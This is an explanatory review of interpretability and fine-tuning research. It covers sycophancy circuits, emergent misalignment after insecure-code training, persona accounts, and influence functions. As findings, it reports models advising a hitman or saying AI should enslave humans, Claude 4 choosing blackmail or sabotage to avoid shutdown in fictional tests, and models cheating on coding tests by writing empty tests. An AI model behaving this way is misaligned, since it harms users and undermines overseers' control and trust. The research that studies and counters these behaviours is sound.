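| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Responding to harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |

The paper's introduction gives the lowest feature similarity as 0.509, but the results table and the discussion both give 0.557, which is the safer figure.

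The activations seem almost unchanged, while the features in the late layer changed a great deal. Part of this contrast comes from the similarity measure. Two activations of equal length with a similarity of 0.96 still differ by about 28% of that length. A large component common to all activations can also hide differences in the rest. The lists (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a similarity of 0.98, but subtracting (10, 0) from both leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. Google's autoencoders subtract a fixed list of this kind before computing the features.

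They also set a reading to zero if it falls below a threshold, so a small shift can switch a feature off. A random shift of the same size might also switch many features on or off. The fall to 0.557 therefore doesn't mean that fine-tuning rewrote almost half of the features.

Chopra also looked up descriptions of the features that changed most and had an AI model sort them into categories. Across the different tasks, some of these features seemed unrelated to the task. Superposition would be expected to produce such side effects, but a feature can also look unrelated because its automatically generated description is poor.

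The study is small, with 100 test examples for each of the three larger tasks and a model of only a billion weights. It also started from a version of Gemma that had already been instruction-tuned, so it shows the effect of one more round of fine-tuning and not how a base model becomes an assistant.

### From wrappers to reused parts

In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" around abilities a model already has. On this view, the old mechanism stays in place, and a small addition changes whether or how the model uses it. Later studies broadly support the idea that fine-tuning works with existing mechanisms, though not only by wrapping them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) note in *Many Biases, One Circuit* that it often strengthens, wraps or bypasses them.

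Du and colleagues found something close to a wrapper in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct after the short reinforcement-learning run that had mainly taught it an answer format. They trained one autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all the later checkpoints together, because an autoencoder trained only on the starting model might have no feature for something the model learned later, and two separately trained autoencoders would number their features differently.

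Only about ten features changed substantially, mostly in late layers. The ones that grew stronger represented arithmetic symbols, mathematical formatting and the beginnings of new steps. When the researchers added these features' directions to the starting model's activations, its share of answers that were both correct and correctly formatted rose to 19.2%, about as high as after reinforcement learning. Adding random directions did not have this effect. The features were therefore enough to reproduce the main effect of the short run, but this doesn't show that they explain the improvement in reasoning from longer training.

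*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base models of 1 to 32 billion weights with their fine-tuned versions. The activations stayed very similar through the middle layers and diverged in the last ones. The attention weights also changed most in the upper layers, so fine-tuning appears to add a wrapper near the output.

But the layers that change most aren't necessarily the best ones to train. In one comparison on school mathematics, a model with LoRA adapters in only its middle layers scored 37.5%, against 28% with adapters in every layer. Training only the top or the bottom fifth of the layers worked less well. Large changes near the output therefore don't prove that a new skill depends mainly on those layers.

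Individual neurons also seem to keep their functions during fine-tuning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base version, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions from pre-training. Other researchers had deliberately trained these models to behave badly or to hide a behaviour, so ordinary post-training may have different effects.

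The wrapper picture leaves out that fine-tuning can damage old abilities as well as redirect them, as the experiments on forgetting showed. Chopra's unrelated features also suggest that even successful fine-tuning may affect more than its target task.

### A circuit for following hints

A *circuit* is a set of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable step. Gupta and colleagues studied a circuit that makes models follow a user's wrong hint, and traced it through several stages of training.

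Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Australia, and a model correctly chooses (A) Canberra over (B) Sydney. If the user adds "I think the answer is B", the model may switch to Sydney. Gupta and colleagues call this *caving*. Besides suggestions from the user, they tried three other hints. One made it look as if the model had already chosen the wrong option, another mentioned something about that option that had no bearing on the question, and the third showed the same question earlier in the prompt with a wrong answer. The caving rate is usually the share of questions that the model answers correctly without the hint but switches to the hinted option with it. They also measured *susceptibility*, which picks up smaller shifts. For a wrong option $X$, it is

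$$\Delta p_X=p(X\mid\text{with hint})-p(X\mid\text{without hint})$$

To find the parts responsible, they used *activation patching*. They first ran the model on the question without the hint and saved the output of one attention head at the last position of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer. They then ran it on the question with the hint, but replaced that head's output with the saved one. If the answer changes back to Canberra, the hint was affecting the answer through that head. Because the rest of the network still receives the hint, patching tests whether the head contributes to caving, not just whether its activity correlates with it.

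Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 attention heads. Patching the eight most influential together reversed 92% of the switches that the researchers had set aside for testing, though they had also used a few of these switches to choose the heads. Patching the top eight heads reversed 85% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, patching the top eight reversed only 44%, so the circuit isn't equally compact in every model.

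The four kinds of hint largely share these heads. In the two models where the researchers tested this, heads chosen using three kinds of hint reversed 60% to 98% of the switches caused by the fourth. But no single head was essential. In four of five models, disabling the most important head reduced caving barely more than disabling a random one.

### What was there before post-training

Gupta and colleagues tested whether post-training teaches models to cave by comparing base and post-trained models in plain text and in the chat format, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. The table gives caving rates for four of their six models, on questions that both versions answered correctly without the hint.

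| Model | Base, plain text | Post-trained, plain text | Base, chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.5% | 25.1% | 2.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.1% | 58.4% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.8% | 19.3% | 45.9% | 14.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 33.1% | 43.0% | 19.4% | 77.4% |

In plain text, the base models caved often, and post-training reduced caving in every model except OLMo 2. The increase in OLMo 2 was no longer statistically significant when the researchers scored written answers instead of the probabilities of the option letters. In the chat columns, post-training seems to have created or greatly increased caving in three of these models, but most of the base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, with or without a hint, so they had few correct answers to abandon.

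The researchers also copied the base model's query and output weights for six of the heads into the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint of Tülu 3 8B, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B. A head's query weights help determine which earlier tokens it attends to, and its output weights determine what it passes on. The caving rate was 80% before the copy and 81% to 82% after. If fine-tuning had caused the caving by changing those weights, restoring the base model's versions should have reduced it.

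In the other direction, copying the first 12 layers of the fine-tuned checkpoint into the base model raised its rate of caving in chat format from 21% to 90%. These layers come before most of the important heads, which suggests that fine-tuning largely changed the information the heads receive. Fine-tuning may still have altered other weights in the heads, so the experiment shows only that fine-tuning didn't build the circuit from scratch.

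### What switches the circuit on

Gupta and colleagues got a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, to cave in chat format by fine-tuning it with LoRA on only about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none of which contained a hint. Its caving rate was 86% to 94%, depending on which examples they drew. The full supervised fine-tuned model, trained on 939,000 examples, caved at a rate of 80%. These rates are high partly because the researchers chose questions on which Meta's chat version of the model had caved, and counted every hinted prompt that the model answered with the wrong option.

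After the short training, the model got 48% to 54% of the questions right without a hint, compared with 73% for the full version. Patching the eight heads the researchers had already found in Meta's chat model still reversed 54% to 73% of its switches, so the new behaviour relied largely on the old circuit. Even training on 200 examples about code raised caving to about the same level, though the eight heads accounted for less of it.

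A prompt could produce part of the same effect. When eight ordinary dialogue turns came before the question, the base model's caving rose from 22% to 69% with no change to its weights. The chat roles mattered in a separate comparison, which combined 11 questions that the model could answer either way with different hints to make 41 test prompts. The model caved on 19 of these when the preceding turns were marked as user and assistant, and on none when the same text had no role labels.

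The researchers then used prompts without hints to measure the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations in one layer, and added the average difference to the base model's activations. Caving rose from 18% to 87%, while adding a random vector of about the same size had no effect. A single direction was enough to trigger the behaviour in these tests, although the circuit behind it includes several heads in different layers.

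### Swapping attention between two checkpoints

Post-training continued to affect the circuit after the circuit became active. Gupta and colleagues compared checkpoints saved after preference training with the final checkpoints, which had also been through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Susceptibility rose in 12 of 13 tests on Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 models, and 11 of the increases were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. They ranged from 0.9 to 11.6 percentage points. The exception was Tülu 3 70B, where the final stage had changed the weights 45 times less than in the 8B model, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning at that size.

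Both checkpoints have the same layers and heads, so the researchers could look for the cause by exchanging *attention patterns*. For each position in the text, a head's attention pattern specifies how much information to take from each earlier position. In six middle layers, they replaced one checkpoint's patterns with those that the other had produced on the same prompt. Everything else, including what each position had to offer, came from the checkpoint's own computation. If $S$ is susceptibility, the share of the difference that the swap moves is

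$$M=\frac{S_{\text{swapped}}-S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{other}}-S_{\text{own}}}$$

If susceptibility is 0.30 in one checkpoint and 0.36 in the other, and the swap moves the first to 0.34, then $M$ is 0.67. For hints in which the user suggests an answer, $M$ was measured at between 0.61 and 0.73 in both model families and in both directions. Much of the effect of the final stage therefore comes from where those six layers attend. The layers are just below the heads that attend most to the letter of the hinted option. Changing attention in those heads alone moved susceptibility by less than half of the difference in OLMo 2 and not at all in Tülu 3.

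This result calls for some caution because the first control experiment on Tülu 3 failed the test the researchers had set in advance. Some randomly chosen sets of layers moved the difference about as much as the middle layers did, and all of these sets included layer 17, which contains one of the circuit's most influential heads. For each model, the researchers then drew 20 new sets that excluded the circuit's main layers, and none moved as much as 30% of the difference. The inclusion of layer 17 is a plausible explanation for the failure, but the researchers found it only after seeing the first results, and the swap experiments used fewer than 60 questions for each model.

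The final stage doesn't have to leave a model this susceptible. Meta's instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B was 15 to 16 points less susceptible than the finished Tülu 3 8B, though both start from the same base model.

### How far the circuit explains sycophancy

The circuit matters much less when a model writes its answer freely. On open trivia questions where the user stated a wrong belief, patching the circuit reversed 15.6% of the switches in Gemma 2 2B, while patching random heads reversed 1.3% to 7.1%. In Llama 3.1 8B, patching the circuit reversed 7.1%, barely more than the best random set. Nearly all the other results come from multiple-choice questions in English, and the patching experiments covered models of up to 14 billion weights.

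The heads mattered more when a user challenged an answer the model had already given. Patching them restored the original answer in 75% of cases in Gemma 2 2B and 44% in Llama 3.1 8B. This agrees with the earlier finding that objections that name no alternative work partly through different heads.

Locating the circuit also doesn't let developers switch it off without side effects. When Gupta and colleagues reduced Gemma 2 2B's attention to the hint to a tenth, they removed 75% of the caving that wrong hints had added, but also 76% of the accuracy that correct hints had added. Attention to what a user says is often useful, and the same heads carry both right and wrong suggestions.

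### Parts from one stage, a trigger from another

In these models, pre-training produced the attention heads that carry information from a hint to the answer. A small amount of assistant training made those heads active in chat format, and the final reinforcement-learning stage increased the hint's influence on the answer. A researcher would therefore attribute this influence to assistant training after testing only chat models, or to pre-training after examining only the heads.

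Researchers can't settle the disagreement by assigning each training stage a share of the behaviour. If caving in chat format requires both the heads and the training that activates them, removing either would eliminate all of the caving. Each stage would then be responsible for 100% of it, and the shares would add up to 200%. There may be no single answer to which stage caused the behaviour, even when researchers know what every stage did.

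Researchers can still ask what would have happened if one stage had been different, and the answer depends on what they hold fixed. Blank and colleagues changed the labels of the preference data while keeping the rest of the training the same, which greatly affected how often Olmo 3 gave in to objections. Preference training can have that effect even if the model's ability to respond to objections came from pre-training.

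Some behaviours are easier to assign to a stage. Researchers at Google DeepMind consider supervised fine-tuning the source of many safety-relevant traits in Gemini, including confusion about dates and, in a highly contrived test, a willingness to blackmail. But Engels and Nanda (2026) report in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* that removing examples of an unwanted trait from the fine-tuning data often failed to remove the trait. For date confusion and blackmail, they found small sets of prompts where using a different model's answers as the examples removed the behaviour, but removing the prompts did not. Tracing the traits to fine-tuning narrowed the search for their cause, but it didn't identify examples that developers could delete to remove them.

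## Why narrow fine-tuning can have broad effects

Fine-tuning on one task can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the training data never mention. In early 2025, researchers trained a chat model to write insecure code and found that it also gave malicious advice to people who asked about boredom or marriage. They used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

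### The insecure-code experiment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer contained only code with a security hole, with no comment or warning. For example, one function for copying a file also let every user of the computer change the copy. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new coding tasks.

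The researchers then asked it eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another AI model graded the answers, and incoherent ones didn't count. About 20% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. Some said AI should enslave humans, and one advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. The researchers had selected these eight questions, and the rate was 6% on a broader set of 48. The effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1, at about 50%, and nearly absent in weaker models.

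Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a security class, so the security holes alone can't explain the change. For comparison, Betley and colleagues also trained other models to comply with harmful requests. Those models complied but did not become broadly misaligned, while the insecure-code models typically still refused such requests, so training on insecure code must have done something other than remove the model's refusals.

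Fine-tuning on number sequences can also cause misalignment. The researchers used a system prompt to tell GPT-4o to be evil, had it continue number sequences, then fine-tuned a fresh copy on the 14,927 results without that prompt. The results often included numbers such as 666 and 911. The new model gave misaligned answers mostly when a question had the same format as the training examples. When the researchers asked the insecure-code models to write their answers as Python code, misalignment also rose in all of them, including some that had seemed unaffected. A developer who tested such a model only with ordinary questions could miss the misalignment.

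Post-training isn't necessary for the effect. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the same data. Because it answered every question with code, they placed each question inside a small web application for the model to complete. The base model then gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version. The exact rates are uncertain, because a line of code that makes a web page display "join my cult" could count as either insecure code or broad misalignment.

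### Each example as evidence about a character

Pre-training teaches a model to imitate many characters, or *personas*. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model* that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. On this view, each training example is evidence about who the assistant is. Training on the answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ makes the assistant more like a character who would give that answer.

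In its strictest form, the idea treats fine-tuning as an application of Bayes' rule. If $P(c)$ is the probability that the assistant is character $c$, then after one example it becomes

$$P(c\mid x,y)=\frac{P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\,P(y\mid x,c')}$$

Suppose the model starts with a 99.9% probability that the assistant is a careful programmer and a 0.1% probability that it is a saboteur. A careful programmer might leave a security hole in 1% of answers, and a saboteur in 50%. One insecure answer raises the probability of the saboteur to about 5%, a second raises it to 71% and a third to 99%. A saboteur would also give bad advice about medicine or marriage, so answers on those subjects change too. But if the user has asked for insecure code, both characters would supply it, so the probabilities don't change. Real training shifts the model more gradually, and Marks and colleagues think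 the strict form of this account goes too far.

The persona account also fits stranger results. Researchers fine-tuned a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states, which was true in the late 1870s and 1880s. Others trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model that it was Pangolin, it answered in German, though its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

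Based on this account, Marks and colleagues recommend training an assistant to say that it can't reveal its instructions if the developer wants them kept secret. An assistant that learned to say it had no instructions would be lying, and might become more willing to lie about other things.

The account also explains *inoculation prompting*, in which a developer keeps unwanted answers in the training data but rewrites the prompts to ask for them. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act, while praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully.

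### Behaviour that doesn't fit a character

Some of what AI assistants do resembles no character in their training data. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, answered no, and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues attribute such lapses to the underlying model's limited skill at portraying a character. Similarly, a novelist who believes that water boils at 50°C will pass the mistake on to the characters. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the account harder to refute, because almost any inhuman behaviour can be attributed to the model's limited skill.

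The assistant's preferences can also affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. In one test, a user told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they would flip a coin, then give it a harmless probability problem if the coin came up heads or ask for help poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The researchers had the model fill in the result of the flip in the user's message. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many versions of this test, its base model gave each result a probability of around 50%, so post-training had evidently changed how the model predicts the user's text as well as how the assistant responds.

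In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to play different characters. They had four models answer a questionnaire about moral values while playing 100 different people. Harmful fine-tuning made the models' answers cruder. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o chose one of the two most extreme ratings 73% of the time, up from 19%. The same character's answers also varied more when a question was repeated. If training had only made the assistant more villainous, the models should still have been able to play the other characters well.

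Much of this damage came from fine-tuning in general. After training on secure code, GPT-4o chose extreme ratings 48% of the time. The average loss of consistency across the four models was 60% after secure code and 75% after insecure code. Scores on a broad knowledge test did not clearly decline, so the models had not simply become less capable. The assistant may shift towards a villain at the same time as all the characters become harder to tell apart.

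Marks and colleagues don't know how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains, and they think the persona account may become less useful as developers do more post-training. Reinforcement learning has taught networks to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't require a persona.

### A solution that is easier to learn

Another explanation is that gradient descent finds the broad change more easily than the narrow one. Soligo and colleagues made this case in 2026, using measures of efficiency and stability, according to Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*

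A toy model with two weights shows how this can happen. Let $m$ be 1 if a question is about medicine and 0 if it isn't, and let the harmfulness of the answer be

$$b = 3g + s\,m$$

The weight $g$ affects every answer, and $s$ affects only medical ones. The factor of 3 represents the network's existing ability to express general harmfulness strongly. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice requires $b$ to be 1 whenever $m$ is 1. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises $g$ three times as fast as $s$ and stops at $g=0.3$ and $s=0.1$. Harmfulness is then 1 for medical answers and 0.9 for all others. The narrow solution, with $g=0$ and $s=1$, fits the training data equally well but needs a much larger change to the weights.

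Harmless examples from other subjects would favour it, since they require $3g$ to be zero. Mixing in harmless examples seems to affect real models too. Betley and colleagues cite experiments in which emergent misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure.

Zhang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, varying how the learning rate rose and fell between runs. To find a narrow solution, they looked for a run that learned the bad advice at least as well as another run but gave better answers elsewhere. The differences between runs shrank as they used more test questions, and no schedule stood out. This is consistent with training strongly favouring the broad solution, though changing the learning rate is only one way to look for a narrow one.

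The two explanations are compatible. A general tendency towards harm might be easy to strengthen because the model can already imitate villains. Marks and colleagues also argue that reusing a character the model has already learned is a simple way to fit post-training data.

Forgetting could also contribute, if narrow training weakens earlier safety training and exposes behaviour from pre-training. On 1,414 everyday questions, Zhang and colleagues found a weak correlation, averaging 0.30, between how harmless a misaligned model's answers were and how harmless the pre-trained model's were. The two models' typical scores also usually differed. Forgetting can't explain why the base model in Betley and colleagues' experiment became misaligned, because it had no earlier safety training.

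### Removing and adding a persona

If fine-tuning selects an existing character, researchers should be able to find a trace of that character in the network beforehand. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for one in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the answer's activations therefore came from the description of the speaker.

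Nadaf collected these differences separately for four fields, including code and sports, and kept the four main directions for each. Each field's four directions and all their combinations form a *subspace*. The subspaces for different fields overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, which suggests that the model represents a reckless coder and a reckless sports adviser in much the same way.

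The next step was to remove the subspace during fine-tuning. If the columns of $U$ are directions at right angles to one another, each of length 1, the activation $h$ becomes

$$h' = h - UU^{\top}h$$

In two dimensions, for example, removing the first direction from (3, 2) leaves (0, 2). When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on bad advice with the subspace removed in this way, it gave no misaligned answers to 83 questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data produced misaligned answers 27.7% of the time, and removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the subspace to the activations of the original model, which had never trained on bad advice. As the added amount grew, the misalignment rate rose from 0% to 45.4%, while adding a random vector had no effect.

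The experiments are good evidence that these directions can carry broad misalignment in this model, and that the model had them before the harmful fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence about why narrow training spreads. With the subspace removed, the model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the test can't show whether learning that advice would cause broad misalignment without the subspace. The subspace also isn't the only possible route to misalignment, since removing it from an already misaligned model reduced misalignment by only about a third. Nadaf extracted the directions from a post-trained model, so they could come from pre-training, post-training or both.

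Nadaf also tested the effect of asking for insecure code. At the first step of training, insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the same code presented as educational material, as the persona account predicts. But most of this push was unrelated to intent, and even ordinary chat data pushed the model the same way. After 375 steps, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5% to 8.0% of the time. The benefit of reframing seen in GPT-4o therefore did not appear in this smaller model, where the whole effect was weak.

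### Villains in the training data

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated what kind of text such characters come from. They fine-tuned four open models, with 7 to 27 billion weights, on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security, which produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. They then used sparse autoencoders to compare each model with a copy trained on good advice from the same field. In the models trained on harmful advice, features for sarcasm, manipulation and "uncensored" AI personas were stronger, and features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's own identity were weaker.

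About a fifth of the features the researchers picked out could cause misalignment when strengthened in a well-behaved model. One feature in Gemma 3 27B normally activates on attempts to put an assistant into an "evil" mode. Strengthening it raised the misalignment rate to 62%, more than any of the harmful fine-tuning did.

Vetter and colleagues looked for matching texts by running a million web documents through the models and ranking them by how strongly they activated each of these features. Many of the top documents were about domination and control or described fictional villains, often on fan sites. The sarcasm features responded to mockery on all kinds of subjects. The documents came from Olmo 3's training data, because the developers of the four models have not published their own. The ranking also shows only which texts activate a feature now, but different texts may have created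 it.

Further training on these documents did not reliably bring out the character, although it might be expected to if the documents had taught it to the models. Vetter and colleagues wrote a prompt for each document so that the document could serve as the answer, and cleaned up the formatting without changing the content. The highest misalignment rate after this training was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. When they instead had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same documents, misalignment reached 10.4%, with under 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers based on random documents led to 4.0% misalignment under the same settings, so the content mattered as well as the form.

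A villainous answer to a user's question suggests that the assistant is a villain, whereas a web page about a villain may teach the model only about that villain. Vetter and colleagues offer a similar interpretation, in which fine-tuning ties an existing persona to the assistant's role. But their experiment doesn't separate the effect of the question-and-answer form from the effect of the wording of AI-written text.

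Zhang and colleagues' results favour the explanation based on form. The researchers trained models on chemistry questions from a public forum, paired with either the answers readers had rated highest or those they had rated lowest. People wrote all the answers, and the low-rated ones still caused broad misalignment. The high-rated ones caused some too, so bad advice did not cause all of the effect. The two studies also used different models and tests.

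### When good behaviour doesn't spread

Developers often have the opposite problem, because the good behaviour they train stays close to the training examples. Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests where an AI could reach its goal, or avoid being shut down, by doing something unethical. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* that the safety training had left a gap, because almost all of it was ordinary chat, while in the tests the model used tools and acted on its own. They think that without relevant training, the model fell back on what it had learned about AI characters in pre-training. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved better in one test when the AI in the scenario was called Claude than when it had another name.

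The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it took the harmful option, averaged over three tests.

| Fine-tuning data | Amount | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI passes up temptations like those in the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the AI explaining its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
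| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

Training on situations like the tests improved results on those tests but not on separate automated audits, which covered other kinds of misbehaviour. A developer who relied on the original tests would have thought the problem was nearly solved. The advice data looked least like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it. Yet the model trained on this data did best on the overall measure of misbehaviour in an older version of the audit.

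The quality of the reasoning in the answers made a large difference. Claude produced the advice data by rewriting each draft answer to match the relevant part of its *constitution*, Anthropic's description of the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the model still made harmful choices 19% of the time. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, even though they contained no example conversations for the model to copy.

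The persona account offers an explanation. Many characters would decline to blackmail someone, including a timid one and one that suspects a test, so an example that gives no reasons hardly distinguishes between them. An example with thoughtful reasoning points to a principled character, who would also behave well in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but the researchers didn't test it against others, such as the greater variety of the advice data.

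Training on descriptions of good character doesn't always work either. After OpenAI trained a model on documents about badly behaved AI, the model did worse on tests that resembled the documents, though the effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning. On more realistic chat and agent tests, models trained on documents about badly behaved AI scored similarly to those trained on documents about well-behaved AI.

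### What decides how far a lesson spreads

How broadly fine-tuning affects a model depends partly on the context in which the model learns. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a model has a default persona, which it adopts without special instructions, and that this persona also affects how it plays every other role. Training that changes the default persona should therefore affect behaviour in many contexts, while training in a role very different from the default should mostly affect that role.

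To test this, they trained 120 models, using two starting models, four behaviours and 15 system prompts. The behaviours were flattering the user, cheating on coding tests, reasoning briefly and mentioning goblins. The goblins came from a real incident at OpenAI, where a model that had been rewarded for creature metaphors in a "nerdy" role began to use them elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues measured how narrowly a behaviour stayed with its training prompt by

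$$\Delta = B_{\text{train}}-\bar{B}_{\text{other}}$$

where $B_{\text{train}}$ is how often the behaviour appears under the training prompt and $\bar{B}_{\text{other}}$ is the average under the other prompts. If a model mentions goblins in 60% of answers under its training prompt and 10% under the others, $\Delta$ is 50 points.

Before training, they also measured how far the activations under each prompt were from those under the default prompt. Behaviours learned under more distant prompts tended to stay narrower, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B. To test whether distance was a cause, they first used ordinary web text to train the model to respond under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would by default. When the model then learned to cheat on coding tests under that prompt, it cheated about as often under other prompts, and $\Delta$ fell from 18.5 points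 to about zero. Similar training broadened the spread in all nine cases they tried. Making the playful mentor more like some other characters also broadened it in most cases, though usually less, so closeness to the default may not be the whole explanation.

These findings suggest another reason why asking for insecure code limits the damage. The request makes the answer less revealing about the assistant's character, and it may also move training further from the model's default behaviour. But Zhao and colleagues tested only whether one behaviour appeared under different system prompts, while emergent misalignment also involves new kinds of behaviour.

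A developer can use the same idea to keep a lesson narrow. Zhao and colleagues added a KL penalty that applies only under the default prompt:

$$L = L_{\text{task}}+\text{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot\mid\text{default})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid\text{default})\bigr)$$

Here $p_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $p$ is the model in training. Qwen3-4B learned to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Without the penalty, it mentioned them in 56% of answers under that prompt and 39% under other prompts. With the penalty, the rates were 61% and 4.5%.

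They also tried a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems. The grading software had a flaw that let the model pass by writing a test that checked nothing. With ordinary GRPO, the model exploited this flaw in 42% to 55% of answers, depending on the prompt, including 54% under a prompt that forbade it. The penalty cut cheating to at most 0.2% under every prompt and kept most of the improvement in real accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty, applied under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but lost much of that improvement.

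Inoculation prompting worked less well here. Models trained with a prompt that encouraged cheating still cheated in 23% to 45% of answers under other prompts, and the results varied widely between runs. Reframing may be less dependable in reinforcement learning, where the model has to discover the bad behaviour, than in supervised fine-tuning, where the developer chooses which answers to reframe.

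## Attempts to trace, remove or confine what a model has learned

Developers can limit how broadly a model applies something it learns only if they know in advance what to watch for. More often, they discover an unwanted property in a finished model and want to know which training examples caused it and how to remove it.

### Estimating the influence of one example

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it, but doing this for every document in a pre-training set would take too much computation. *Influence functions*, a tool from statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining.

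Suppose a model has trained on $N$ examples, one of which is $z$, and researchers want to explain how well it predicts another text, $z'$. If the developers had left $z$ out, the loss on $z'$ would have changed by roughly

$$\Delta L(z')\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ measures how the loss on the training example $z$ changes with each weight. $H$ is the *Hessian*, a table of how the slope of the loss for each weight changes when any weight moves. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse of $H$ gives an estimate of how the weights would have differed without $z$, and the gradient for $z'$ converts that difference into a change in the loss on $z'$. A large positive result means the model would have predicted $z'$ worse without $z$.

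A model with a single weight shows how close the estimate comes. The weight is the model's guess for every example, and the examples are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6. With a squared-error loss, training settles on their average, 3. The gradient for the example 6 is 2 × (3 − 6) = −6 and the Hessian is 2, so leaving out the 6 should change the weight by ¼ × (−6 ÷ 2) = −0.75, to 2.25. Retraining on the other three numbers gives 2. The formula treats each example as a small part of the total, so the error shrinks as the dataset grows.

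For a language model, the formula takes far too much computation to evaluate exactly. The Hessian has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> entries for a model with 7 billion weights. Researchers also need the gradient of every training example they consider, and they usually have to recompute these gradients for each new text they want to explain.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, reduced both costs enough to study models with up to 52 billion weights. They treated the layers as independent, replaced each layer's part of the Hessian with a product of much smaller tables, and shared gradient calculations among dozens of texts. One text was an AI assistant's plea not to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential training passages only had words in common with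 the plea, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the most influential passages were related to the plea by theme. The top passage was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal begs its crew to stay, and another described a man close to death in a desert.

Influence was also spread over many passages, so typical answers did not come from a handful of memorised documents. But Grosse and colleagues could search only a fraction of the pre-training data, and they studied only pre-trained models, while the plea came from a fine-tuned one.

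The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop training language models well before that. The usual corrections make the calculation possible, but it then estimates the effect of a small adjustment near the finished weights rather than the effect of training again without an example. Looking at one example at a time can also miss the combined effect of a group. If ten web pages state the same fact, leaving out all ten removes the fact from what the model learns, even though leaving out any one of them may change nothing.

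### Checking what tracing finds

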